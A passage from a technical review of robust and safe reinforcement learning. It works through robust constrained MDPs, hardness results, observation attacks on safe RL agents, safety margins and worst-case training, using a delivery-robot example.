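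For each target, the algorithm repeatedly reduces whichever shortfall is larger. It never adds the two gradients, so they can't cancel each other out as they can in Lagrangian methods. In tests on small random environments with five constraints, it quickly found policies that met the limits and performed well on the main objective. Lagrangian methods failed to find an acceptable policy in some settings.

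The paper originally claimed the first guarantee of finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP, but an erratum now withdraws that guarantee. The proof relied on the claim that the search for each target can't get stuck at a poor policy. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes this claim with a counterexample that has three states and two environments. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. A search that starts at the worse policy and takes small enough steps stays there, because every small change increases the worst-case cost. The method of raising and lowering the target is still correct, but it needs a reliable way to test each target. The experiments suggest that the method can work well on small problems, but they don't show how often it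 would fail on others.

Ma and colleagues' method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), also keeps a target for the return. In each round it estimates the policy's worst-case return and its worst-case result on each constraint, then does one of three things:

1. If the policy meets the constraints and the target within a tolerance, RRPO saves it and sets the target to its return.
2. If the policy misses a constraint by more than the tolerance, RRPO changes the policy to improve its result on that constraint.
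3. If only the return falls too far short, RRPO changes the policy to increase the return.

As printed, step 1 changes the target but not the policy, so the same policy would pass again in the next round. A working version would presumably have to keep improving the return at that point.

RRPO's guarantee includes an error that more training can't remove. After $T$ rounds, the expected shortfall in return is of order

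$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+c,$$

where $c$ is the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two environments in the uncertainty set. The tolerance on the constraints contains the same two terms. An earlier version of the paper left out $c$, and Ma and colleagues added it after a public review found an error in the proof. The corrected guarantee is useful when the environments are nearly identical. For the machine, $c$ is 0.5, and a tolerance of that size would accept a machine that never calls for service, since it misses the requirement by only 0.1.

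The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. One used a grid with a short path and a long one, much like the delivery robot's choice. The agent trained on a floor where it never slipped and was tested on a slippery one. RRPO learned to take the long path, while a similar method without robustness took the short one. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, Ma and colleagues increased gravity by 20% and penalised speeding. Under the stronger gravity, RRPO had a much lower penalty than the non-robust method.

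These two comparisons show that planning for a changed environment helps, but they don't test whether avoiding Lagrange multipliers helps. A third experiment, with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, compares RRPO with a robust method that uses Lagrange multipliers. RRPO got more reward within the energy limit. This supports the approach, but one task isn't enough to show that the duality gap caused the difference.

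### When different places share an unknown fact

The results so far take the uncertainty set as given. Its shape also affects how hard the problem is, and the shape that makes dynamic programming possible is often unrealistic. Suppose the robot's route has two crossings, and the operator knows that at most one of them is slippery. The chance of a fall is 0.3 at a slippery crossing and 0.02 at a normal one. In the worst case the robot falls with probability

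$$1-0.7\times0.98=31.4\%.$$

A rectangular adversary chooses separately for each crossing, so it makes both slippery, and the probability rises to $1-0.7^2=51\%$. If the robot earns 10 for arriving and a detour returns 6, the rectangular model recommends the detour. The route with the crossings actually returns at least 6.86. The difference grows with the number of crossings:

| Crossings on the route | Worst-case chance of a fall, at most one slippery | Worst-case chance of a fall, rectangular model |
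|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 51% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 97.2% |

The rectangular model is still safe to use because it contains every combination that the operator considers possible, so a policy that meets the limit in the model also meets it on the real route. But the model may rule out good routes or leave the robot with no acceptable policy.

Both models can give the same worst case even when the crossings share an unknown fact. If a wet site makes every crossing slippery, the rectangular adversary's choice to make them all slippery is a real possibility, so the worst case is the same for a robot that can't adapt. The models differ when a bad result in one place makes a good result elsewhere more likely, or when the robot can learn from one crossing about the next. Contextual MDPs usually allow this learning because the context stays fixed for the whole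 episode.

Some ways of linking the crossings keep the problem manageable. If the robot can tell afterwards whether a crossing was slippery, we can add the number of remaining slippery crossings to the state. The adversary then has a budget of one, and dynamic programming gives the correct 31.4%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* discusses such uncertainty sets under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

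Another option is $r$-rectangularity, in which each transition distribution is a fixed blend of $r$ basic distributions. The adversary chooses each basic distribution once, and that choice applies wherever the distribution appears. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues note that such problems can still be solved in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The designer has to find a link that fits one of these patterns, and a general contextual MDP may not fit any of them.

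### How hard the problem becomes without rectangularity

Many of the relevant results show that a problem is NP-hard. An efficient method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems. Nobody has found an efficient method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, but it is easy with only two possible environments, because the operator can calculate the policy's result in each and take the worse one. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even with two environments. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

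For example, suppose an agent goes through four stages, which are assigned the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 4, and turns left or right at each one. In one environment, turning left incurs a cost equal to the stage's number and turning right incurs none. In the other environment, the costs are swapped. A deterministic policy therefore divides the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case cost is the larger sum. The lowest possible worst case is 9, half the total, because 3 + 6 and 5 + 4 both equal 9. The worst case can be reduced to half the total only when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, so a method for finding the best policy would also solve the partition problem of deciding whether such a split exists.

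The agent could reach an average cost of half the total by tossing a coin at every stage, without solving anything. Li therefore adds a second choice to each stage, which adds a cost unless the agent commits to one side. This keeps the problem NP-hard for randomised policies.

An agent with memory could solve these examples easily, because its first turn reveals which environment it is in and it can then avoid every later cost. In the example with four numbers, its worst-case cost is 3 instead of 9. Li considers only memoryless policies because the storage needed for a policy that uses the full history can grow exponentially with the length of the task. The proofs show that the calculation is still hard when learning is ruled out, but they don't show that learning agents must do badly when the environment is unknown.

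In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) find a similar connection between learning and dynamic programming. They consider 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary can observe, whether the agent may randomise, and the shape of the uncertainty set. All 36 have some form of rectangularity, but dynamic programming can still fail in five. In those five, the agent can learn about the adversary, but the dynamic programming equation doesn't account for the value of that information. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores and then adapts. They prove that it approaches the best result when the adversary's choice stays fixed and future rewards are weighted heavily enough, so an operator with a short deployment can't rely on that guarantee.

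### Why adding a limit is enough

Keeping the uncertainty set rectangular does not avoid these difficulties. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding even a near-optimal memoryless policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard when the adversary may choose the transitions separately for every state and action. Unless P = NP, no repair to the epigraph method or RRPO can guarantee finding such a policy efficiently in every case.

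The epigraph form shows how a limit causes this. For each target, the adversary chooses the transitions and whether to attack the return or the limit on harm. It can choose the transitions separately in each place, but it must attack the same one, return or limit, throughout the task. This shared choice breaks rectangularity, just as the rule that only one crossing can be slippery does. By adding the limit, the designer has therefore unintentionally introduced a shared unknown, even if nothing in the environment links one place with another.

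Judging policies by regret doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard under rectangular uncertainty, even without a limit on harm.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular robot's problem may be much easier. The operator can also reliably solve part of the problem. With a single limit and rectangular uncertainty, dynamic programming can minimise the worst-case harm while ignoring the reward. If that minimum is within the limit, the operator has a safe policy to fall back on, and if it isn't, no policy meets the limit for that uncertainty set. This method no longer works with two limits, because deciding whether one policy can meet both is as hard as deciding whether one policy can meet a single limit and a target return.

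## Does a safe policy stay safe when conditions change?

Many safe RL methods avoid the difficulties of the robust constrained MDP by enforcing the safety limit in only one environment, with accurate sensors. A policy that is safe there may break the limit after a small change in conditions. The best policy is especially vulnerable because it usually operates right at the limit.

### Why the best safe policy uses its whole allowance

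*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines a tempting policy as one with a higher return than the best policy within the limit. At the damp site with a 5% limit, the best safe policy is the coin toss between the paths, which has a fall rate of exactly 5% and a return of 8.5. Always taking the short path is a tempting policy because its return is 9.

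Every tempting policy earns more than the best safe policy, so it must break the limit. To earn more than 8.5, the robot has to take the short path on more than half its trips, so it falls on more than 5% of them.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if any policy is tempting, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly $\kappa$. Suppose the best safe policy $\pi^*$ had a lower cost, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy. Before each episode, the agent could choose $\pi'$ with probability

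$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi^*)}$$

and $\pi^*$ otherwise. This mixture has an expected cost of $\kappa$ and earns more than $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ wasn't the best safe policy after all. For example, a robot that takes the short path on 30% of trips falls on 3% of them and earns 8.3. If it instead always takes the short path in two episodes out of seven, its falls rise to 5% and its return to 8.5.

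The proof needs a policy space that contains such mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore add an indicator to the usual policies. The agent draws the indicator at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Without mixtures the result can fail. For example, a robot that had to commit to one path for good would choose the long path at the damp site and use none of its allowance. They argue that the indicator is usually unnecessary because some ordinary policy normally has a cost exactly at the limit. This argument is incomplete, because that policy may not be the best safe one. In a finite MDP with known transitions, however, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so the result holds without the indicator.

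A small change in the floor can then make the robot break the limit. If the chance of a fall on the short path rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the robot falls on 6% of trips, while its return drops only from 8.5 to 8.4. The dry site has no tempting policies, because always taking the short path earns the most and leads to falls on only 2% of trips. The chance of a fall on that site's short path could rise to 0.05 before the robot broke the limit.

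### Why a higher reward can be a warning sign

Suppose the robot has a sensor that estimates the chance of a fall, and it takes the short path just often enough to keep expected falls at 5%. If the sensor reads 0.08 at the damp site, the robot takes the short path on 62.5% of trips. It then falls on 6.3% of trips but earns 8.63, so an operator who watched only the return would think the robot had improved.

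A false observation changes what the agent does in each state but not the environment, so the agent and its faulty sensor together act like a different policy in the same MDP. If that policy earns more reward than the best safe one, it is a "tempting" policy and must break the safety limit. The same argument applies to errors in carrying out actions, but not to changes in the environment. When a damp floor dries out, for example, the robot earns more reward and falls less often. Harm can also rise while reward drops, as it does when the chance of a fall rises to 0.12.

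Liu and colleagues use this argument to design an attack. At each step, their maximum-reward attacker shows the agent whichever false observation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one leads to the highest estimated future reward. A maximum-cost attacker does the same for future cost. Earlier attacks on RL agents tried to reduce the reward, but Liu and colleagues point out that a sharp drop in reward may alert the operator, whereas a safety signal may not change until the agent hits something.

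The possible damage depends on how sharply the policy reacts to what it observes. Let $L$ be the policy's smoothness constant, so that an observation error of size $\epsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total. (A smoother policy has a smaller $L$.) If $C_m$ is the largest cost of a single step and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step, the expected cost of a safe policy under attack is at most

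$$\kappa+\frac{2\,C_m\,L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\big(1-\gamma+4\gamma\,L\epsilon\big)\,\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p\big).$$

The extra harm therefore vanishes as the product of the smoothness constant and the disturbance size approaches zero. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight for this reason, but it is very loose at realistic values. With the discount factor of 0.995 from their experiments, the bound is lower than the largest possible total cost only if a false observation changes the action probabilities by less than about 0.13 percentage points. Keeping away from danger also barely lowers the bound, because the factor $1-\gamma$ shrinks $p$ to at most 0.005, which is small compared with the $\gamma$ of 0.995.

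### What the attacks did to trained agents

Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In the Run task, the agent must move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than that circle. The cost limit was 5 per episode. The table compares a standard safe RL method, PPO-Lagrangian, with a version trained under the maximum-reward attack. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

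| Task | Standard: reward, no noise | Standard: cost, no noise | Standard: cost, random noise | Standard: cost, maximum-reward attack | Trained under attack: reward, no noise | Trained under attack: cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0 | 20.5 | 78.8 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
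| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 123 | 3.0 |

The standard agents stayed within the limit in all six tasks when their observations were accurate. Random noise alone made them exceed it in four tasks, and the maximum-reward attack made them exceed it in all six. Three other safe RL algorithms also failed under attack.

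The theorem about the spent allowance doesn't fully explain these failures, because most of the agents were well below the cost limit of 5. In Car-Run, for example, the agent had used almost none of its allowance, but it was probably driving just below the speed limit. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, however small the excess, so a small error can take the agent from almost no violations to a violation at almost every one of 200 steps. A low average cost therefore doesn't show that a policy has room for error.

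The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks, so an operator monitoring only the reward would have missed the failure. In Car-Circle the reward dropped by a third and in Drone-Circle by 83%, which an operator would probably have noticed. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that minimises reward, the usual test in robust RL, on four of the tasks, and the cost never exceeded 1.2. Someone who ran only that test would have concluded that these agents were safe under attack.

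Adversarial training helped a great deal. It collects the agent's experience during the attack and gradually increases the size of the permitted error. Under the maximum-reward attack, the agents trained this way stayed within the limit in five of the six tasks. Without noise, however, they earned between 11% and 49% less reward than the standard agents. But with FOCOPS, another safe RL algorithm, adversarial training lowered the cost under attack in Car-Circle from 48.9 to 0.8 without reducing the reward.

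In theory, a policy that stays safe under the true maximum-cost attack is safe under every false observation of the same size. The experiments don't achieve this guarantee, because the attackers rely on learned estimates of future reward and cost. In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack caused nearly twice as much harm as the maximum-cost attack, which couldn't happen if the maximum-cost attack were exact. In Drone-Circle, the agent trained under the maximum-reward attack had a cost of 12.3 under an older attack that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible.

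The bound suggests that training the policy to react less sharply to its observations could help. Liu and colleagues tested an existing method that does this, and it reduced the cost under the maximum-reward attack from 184 to 12 in Car-Run but made no difference in Ant-Run. Making the policy more random didn't help, and in Car-Run the most random setting had the highest cost under that attack. By contrast, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) found that randomness in the agent's actions can help, because an entropy bonus steers learning towards states with many safe actions still available. The two findings are compatible, since an agent that acts partly at random has to leave room for its own errors, but a well-chosen false observation can push it towards danger at every step.

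### What a safety margin costs

The simplest remedy is to train the agent to a stricter limit than the real one. The robot can allow for a higher chance of a fall than the 0.1 that the operator expects, and take the short path less often. If the damp site turns out as expected, the margin has these effects:

| Highest chance of a fall that the robot allows for | Trips on the short path | Falls at the damp site | Return at the damp site |
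|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 5% | 8.50 |
| 0.12 | 42% | 4.2% | 8.42 |
| 0.15 | 33% | 3.3% | 8.33 |
| 0.30 | 17% | 1.7% | 8.17 |

The optimal Lagrange multiplier at the damp site is 10, so each percentage point of margin lowers the return by 0.1. An operator who has already solved the constrained problem can therefore estimate how much a small margin will lower the return.

In this example, the margin is a worst-case limit over an uncertainty set. Robust shields and the dual-robustness method build in such a margin from the start. None of these methods removes the boundary. A robot that allows for a chance of 0.12 falls on exactly 5% of trips when the chance is 0.12, and on 5.4% when it is 0.13. Robustness conflicts more with reward than with safety, because a robot that gives up some reward becomes both safer and more robust.

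A uniform margin wastes reward in places that the designer understands well. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, make the margin depend on the state and action. They begin with domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many simulators with different physical parameters. They then replace the cost with

$$\tilde C(s,a)=C(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v(s,a)$ measures how much the simulators disagree about the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that simulator errors could add, a policy that keeps $\tilde C$ within the limit is safe in the real environment.

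As and colleagues trained SPiDR only in simulation, then tested it on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within them. SPiDR's safety margin reduced reward only slightly on the four-legged robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomisation because its slower driving stopped it from overshooting the target. These results are encouraging, but they come from only five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

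Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect measure of error, because they can all be wrong in the same way. If every simulator has a dry floor, their predictions for the short path agree, so the penalty nearly disappears and the robot has no safety margin at a wet site. Another limitation, which As and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent may avoid rewarding situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

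### Whether the weakness persists

Results from 2026 suggest that a safe policy can become unsafe when conditions change, although how unsafe depends on the kind of disturbance. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) compares several ways to prepare a policy for dynamics that differ from those in training. Policies trained in a single simulator, with domain randomisation, or against false observations all kept high rewards but severely broke the cost limit. Adversarial training on observations, like that of Liu and colleagues, therefore doesn't necessarily protect an agent from changes in dynamics, such as a different floor. The method that stayed within the limit began cautiously and adapted as it gathered information about its new environment.

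Sensors are still a weak point too. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack that doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so keeping a policy secret is not enough to protect it.

Small errors in the agent's actions can be much less harmful. *EpiFlow* (2026) tests a method that learns from recorded data which states allow the agent to stay safe. The tests disturbed each action by 5%, 10% or 20% of its permitted range in a boat task and two simulated walking tasks. Under small and moderate disturbances, safety costs rose only mildly, while reward fell more. This is good evidence that a safe policy need not be fragile, but weak evidence about how it would handle false observations chosen to cause harm.

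### Testing for a margin before deployment

An operator can test for a margin directly. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi et al., 2026) proposes running a policy under many combinations of sensor and actuator noise. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget, so an agent can't pass by stopping immediately. The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure at each noise level, and approves the policy only for levels where this bound is acceptable.

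A policy on the boundary will usually fail such a test, even if nothing has changed. To show with 90% confidence that failures occur in at most 5% of episodes, a policy needs at least 45 episodes without a failure. If only falls count as failures, a robot that falls in exactly 5% of episodes has about a 10% chance of passing, and one that falls in 1.7% has a 47% chance. A longer test would raise the second robot's chance of passing, but the first robot's would never exceed 10%.

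These trials require running the new policy, which is a problem when failures are dangerous. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead test the new policy on data from one that is already operating safely. Suppose a robot's current policy takes the short path on one trip in six, and the operator wants to switch to a policy that takes it on half of trips. At a site where each short trip has a 0.12 chance of a fall, 600 trips under the current policy include about 100 short trips and 12 falls. The new policy would take the short path three times as often, so each fall is counted three times. This gives an estimate of about 36 falls in 600 trips, or 6%, and the operator can reject the new policy without running it.

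Tangri and Calliess approve a new policy only when an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit. The amount of data needed depends on the slack, which is how far the policy's real expected cost is below the limit. Apart from a small correction for cutting trajectories short, the slack is at least the margin the designer left in simulation minus the largest error the simulator could cause. For example, suppose the limit is falling on 5% of trips, and the designer leaves a margin of one percentage point by training the robot to a 4% limit in simulation. If falls are 1.2 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the robot will fall on 4.8% of real trips, which leaves a slack of only 0.2 points.

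As the slack approaches zero, the required data grows without limit. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound implies that approving this robot with at most a 5% chance of error would take an average of at least 167,000 trips by the current robot. A robot with a slack of 1.5 points would need at least 1,600, and its return would be only about 0.09 lower. The extra slack may therefore be worth the lower return just because it makes safety much easier to prove.

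The method was tested on three simulated tasks, using training simulators designed to understate the danger. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy had to stay below 10%, and the method met this requirement in all three tasks. It also earned more reward than SPiDR, which stayed safe but needed a penalty tuned to each environment. An older testing method was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. An algorithm that learned directly in the real environment (also simulated here) earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

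The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, but only if the real environment stays the same. If the floor becomes wetter after the test, data from the earlier trips no longer reflect current conditions, so the operator has to collect new data before relying on the result again.

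## Does preparing for the worst case help in new environments?

A safety margin protects the robot if a floor is wetter than expected, but it is less clear that the same caution helps at sites the robot has never visited. It may help because a policy trained against strong disturbances has already coped with harder conditions than it is likely to meet. Suppose the robot trains at dry and damp sites. If it maximises its average return, it learns to take the short path and earns only 7 at a wet site. If an adversary can also make the floor wet during training, the robot learns to take the long path and earns 8 at the wet site.

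The argument against preparing for the worst case is that caution lowers return in ordinary conditions. At a dry site the cautious robot earns 8 instead of 9.8, and it never learns that the floor is dry. If the new sites that aren't wet are half dry and half damp, the cautious robot has the higher average return only if more than 58% of all new sites are wet.

### Averages, worst fractions and adversaries

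Training methods differ in how they combine a policy's results across environments. If $\rho$ is the distribution of training environments, the three common scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,P_c)\big]\\
\text{worst fraction } \epsilon\text{:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,P_c)\ \big|\ J(\pi,P_c)\le q_\epsilon(\pi)\big]\\
\text{adversary:}\quad & \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\ J(\pi,\nu)
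\end{aligned}$$

Here $q_\epsilon(\pi)$ is the return that the policy $\pi$ fails to exceed in a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments, and $\nu$ is the adversary's policy for disturbing the agent, chosen from a permitted set $\mathcal{N}$.

*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) notes that average performance can be close to its maximum even when performance drops sharply in some environments. For example, a policy that earns 10 in 95% of environments and 0 in the rest averages 9.5, which is higher than the average of a policy that earns 9 everywhere. But over the worst 5% of environments, the first policy averages 0 and the second averages 9.

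The worst-fraction score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over environments. It is calculated from the same distribution over environments as the average, but leaves out every environment where the policy does well. Which environments are left out depends on the policy, so the training set changes as the agent improves.

Specifying an adversary requires no probabilities, only a limit on its power. Unlike a fixed condition such as a slippery floor, an adversary can also react during an episode. For example, it can push a walking robot just as the robot lifts a foot.

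### What the early methods achieved

SPiDR starts from domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many varied simulators, usually to maximise its average return. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* that this has worked in many tasks, but their test shows how it can fail. A robot that collects empty cans can search for one or wait for someone to bring it one. An unsuccessful search drains the battery and incurs a large penalty. In the seven training environments, searches succeeded 85% to 90% of the time, so a version of domain randomisation produced a policy that searched whether the battery was high or low. In the test environment, searches succeeded only 10% of the time, and this policy earned little.

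EPOpt, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of the same name, trains on the worst fraction. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw 240 combinations of physical properties, such as body mass and ground friction.
2. Run the current policy once in a simulator with each combination.
3. Keep only the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%.
4. Update the policy using those runs.

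A run can also go badly by chance, so part of the protection EPOpt gives is against bad luck rather than difficult physics. In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, a standard algorithm trained with a single torso mass produced policies that fell over when the mass changed slightly. EPOpt, trained on a range of masses, produced policies that hopped successfully at almost every mass tested.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a robot's policy against an adversary. They argued that modelling errors act like extra forces. High friction, for example, is like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. The adversary is a second agent that applies forces to the robot's body and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two, improving one policy while keeping the other fixed.

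Pinto and colleagues trained their agents with standard masses and friction, then tested them with other values. On the hopper and the running robot HalfCheetah, their method achieved much higher reward than ordinary training for most combinations of mass and friction. This may be because, while the hopper was on the ground, the adversary pushed it in a way that reduced friction, so it had in effect trained on slippery floors.

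They also compared the adversary's strength to EPOpt's worst fraction, since a stronger adversary makes the agent train on worse outcomes. This is only an analogy, because a limit on force doesn't determine how often such a force occurs. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) summarises other problems that later researchers found with the method. Training can be unstable even in simple linear systems, and without an explicit measure of risk the agent may fail to avoid catastrophes.

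### The price in ordinary conditions

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, measure what caution costs. They distinguish the nominal model, which is the designer's best guess, from the worst model in the uncertainty set, and maximise a weighted sum of the returns under each:

$$\lambda\,J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst}}(\pi).$$

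A weight of $\lambda=1$ ignores robustness, and $\lambda=0$ gives the robust MDP. When only the rewards are uncertain, a form of linear programming finds the best policies for every weight at once. The designer can then see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a policy, instead of guessing a weight in advance.

One example is a machine whose running cost rises by an uncertain amount as it wears out. At each stage, the operator can replace it at a known cost. The best policy for the nominal model has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy has costs of 18.76 and 25.68, so it raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. Other policies fall between these two.

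Suppose the delivery robot's nominal site is dry and its uncertainty set contains all three sites. The short path has a nominal return of 9.8 and a worst-case return of 7, while the long path returns 8 in both cases. The robot should take the short path if $\lambda$ is above about 0.36.

Uncertain transitions make the weighted problem harder. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, an agent at a junction can take a guaranteed reward of 5 or a gamble that returns 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst one. The left route does not lead to the junction under the nominal model, so arriving from the left shows that this model is wrong, and the agent should take the 5. If the agent arrives from the right and the two models have equal weight, it should gamble, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. The best action therefore depends on the agent's route, which gives evidence about the true model that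 a policy based only on the current state cannot use.

EPOpt's results show a similar trade-off in deep RL. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the fraction of runs used for training and tested each hopper policy on a grid of physical properties:

| Fraction of runs used | Average return | 10th percentile of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3,133 | 1,516 |
| 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| 30% | 3,121 | 1,635 |
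| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Reducing the share of runs used for each update from 75% to 10% lowered the average by only 2% and raised the 10th percentile by 88%. Reducing it to 5% lowered both, possibly because that left only 12 of the 240 runs.

Preparing for the worst case doesn't always lower measured scores in undisturbed conditions. Pinto and colleagues compared the best policies from each method in those conditions. Adversarial training scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and on a two-legged walker (5,854 against 5,418), and it scored within about 1% of ordinary training on the other three tasks. Ordinary training therefore can't have found the best policy for the undisturbed environment in the two tasks where it scored lower. The adversary probably helped the search. Scores in an experiment like this depend on the training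 method as well as the objective, so a gain from better training can hide the loss that the objective causes.

### How large should the uncertainty set be?

Xu and Mannor keep the uncertainty set fixed and change the weight. Most robust methods instead put all the weight on the worst case, so the size of the set determines how cautious the policy is. Suppose the robot's set contains every floor up to some highest chance of a fall:

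| Highest chance of a fall in the set | Path chosen | Guaranteed return within the set | Return at dry site | Return at damp site | Return at wet site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Short | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.15 | Short | 8.5 | 9.8 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.30 | Long | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The smallest set gives the best guarantee, but it doesn't hold at damp and wet sites, which lie outside the set. The robot changes its path only when the highest chance in the set passes 0.2. Below that point, enlarging the set lowers the guarantee without changing what the robot does. In a task with many decisions, each decision may change at a different set size, so the policy becomes cautious more gradually as the set grows.

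A set can also be too large to be useful. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that earlier adversarial methods assume the set is already well tuned, and proposes a method for cases where the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions. Minimax regret addresses the same problem by ignoring environments where no policy can do well.

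If the designer is more confident about some limits than others, several sets may describe this better than one. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a series of sets, each inside the next and each with its own confidence level. Suppose the operator is 50% confident that the chance of a fall is at most 0.05, 90% confident that it is at most 0.15, and certain that it is at most 0.3. The worst distribution that fits these beliefs has an average chance of

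$$0.5\times0.05+0.4\times0.15+0.1\times0.3=0.115.$$

The short path then has a worst-case return of 8.85, so the robot should take it. With only the largest set, it would take the long path. Xu and Mannor prove that the problem with several sets reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with one set, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time under mild conditions. For the robot, that single set contains fall probabilities of up to 0.115.

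The shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size because, as Moos and colleagues point out, a policy is robust only to the variations that the adversary controls. Enlarging the set in the wrong direction, for example by including the impossible combinations that a rectangular set allows, makes the policy more cautious without preparing it for the change it will meet.

### What a pessimistic estimate guarantees

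Zhang and colleagues use worst-case training to obtain a guarantee for an environment that provides no data before deployment. They begin with an estimate $f(\pi)$ that never exceeds the policy's true return $J(\pi)$ in the new environment, and choose the policy $\pi_f$ with the highest estimate. The true return of $\pi_f$ is then at least $f(\pi_f)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the new environment,

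$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)-f(\pi_f)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)-f(\pi^*).$$

The first step holds because $f$ never overestimates, and the second because $\pi_f$ has the highest estimate. The chosen policy is therefore worse than the best one by at most the amount by which $f$ underestimates the best one.

A robust MDP gives such an estimate if the operator knows how much the new environment can differ from a training environment. Suppose the robot trains at a dry site, where the chance of a fall is 0.02, and the operator knows that the chance at the new site differs by at most 0.1. The short path then returns at least 8.8 at the new site, so the robot can take it with a guaranteed return higher than the long path's.

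Zhang and colleagues also claim that a less pessimistic estimate leads directly to better performance. Their proof shows only that the bound on the shortfall improves. The shortfall itself can grow, as it does in this example at a new site that turns out to be dry:

| | Short path | Long path | Path chosen | Bound on shortfall | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 9.8 | 8 | | | |
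| Estimate that subtracts 2 from each return | 7.8 | 6 | Short | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case with a fall chance of up to 0.21 | 7.9 | 8 | Long | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The worst-case estimate is closer to the truth for both paths, but it ranks them in the wrong order.

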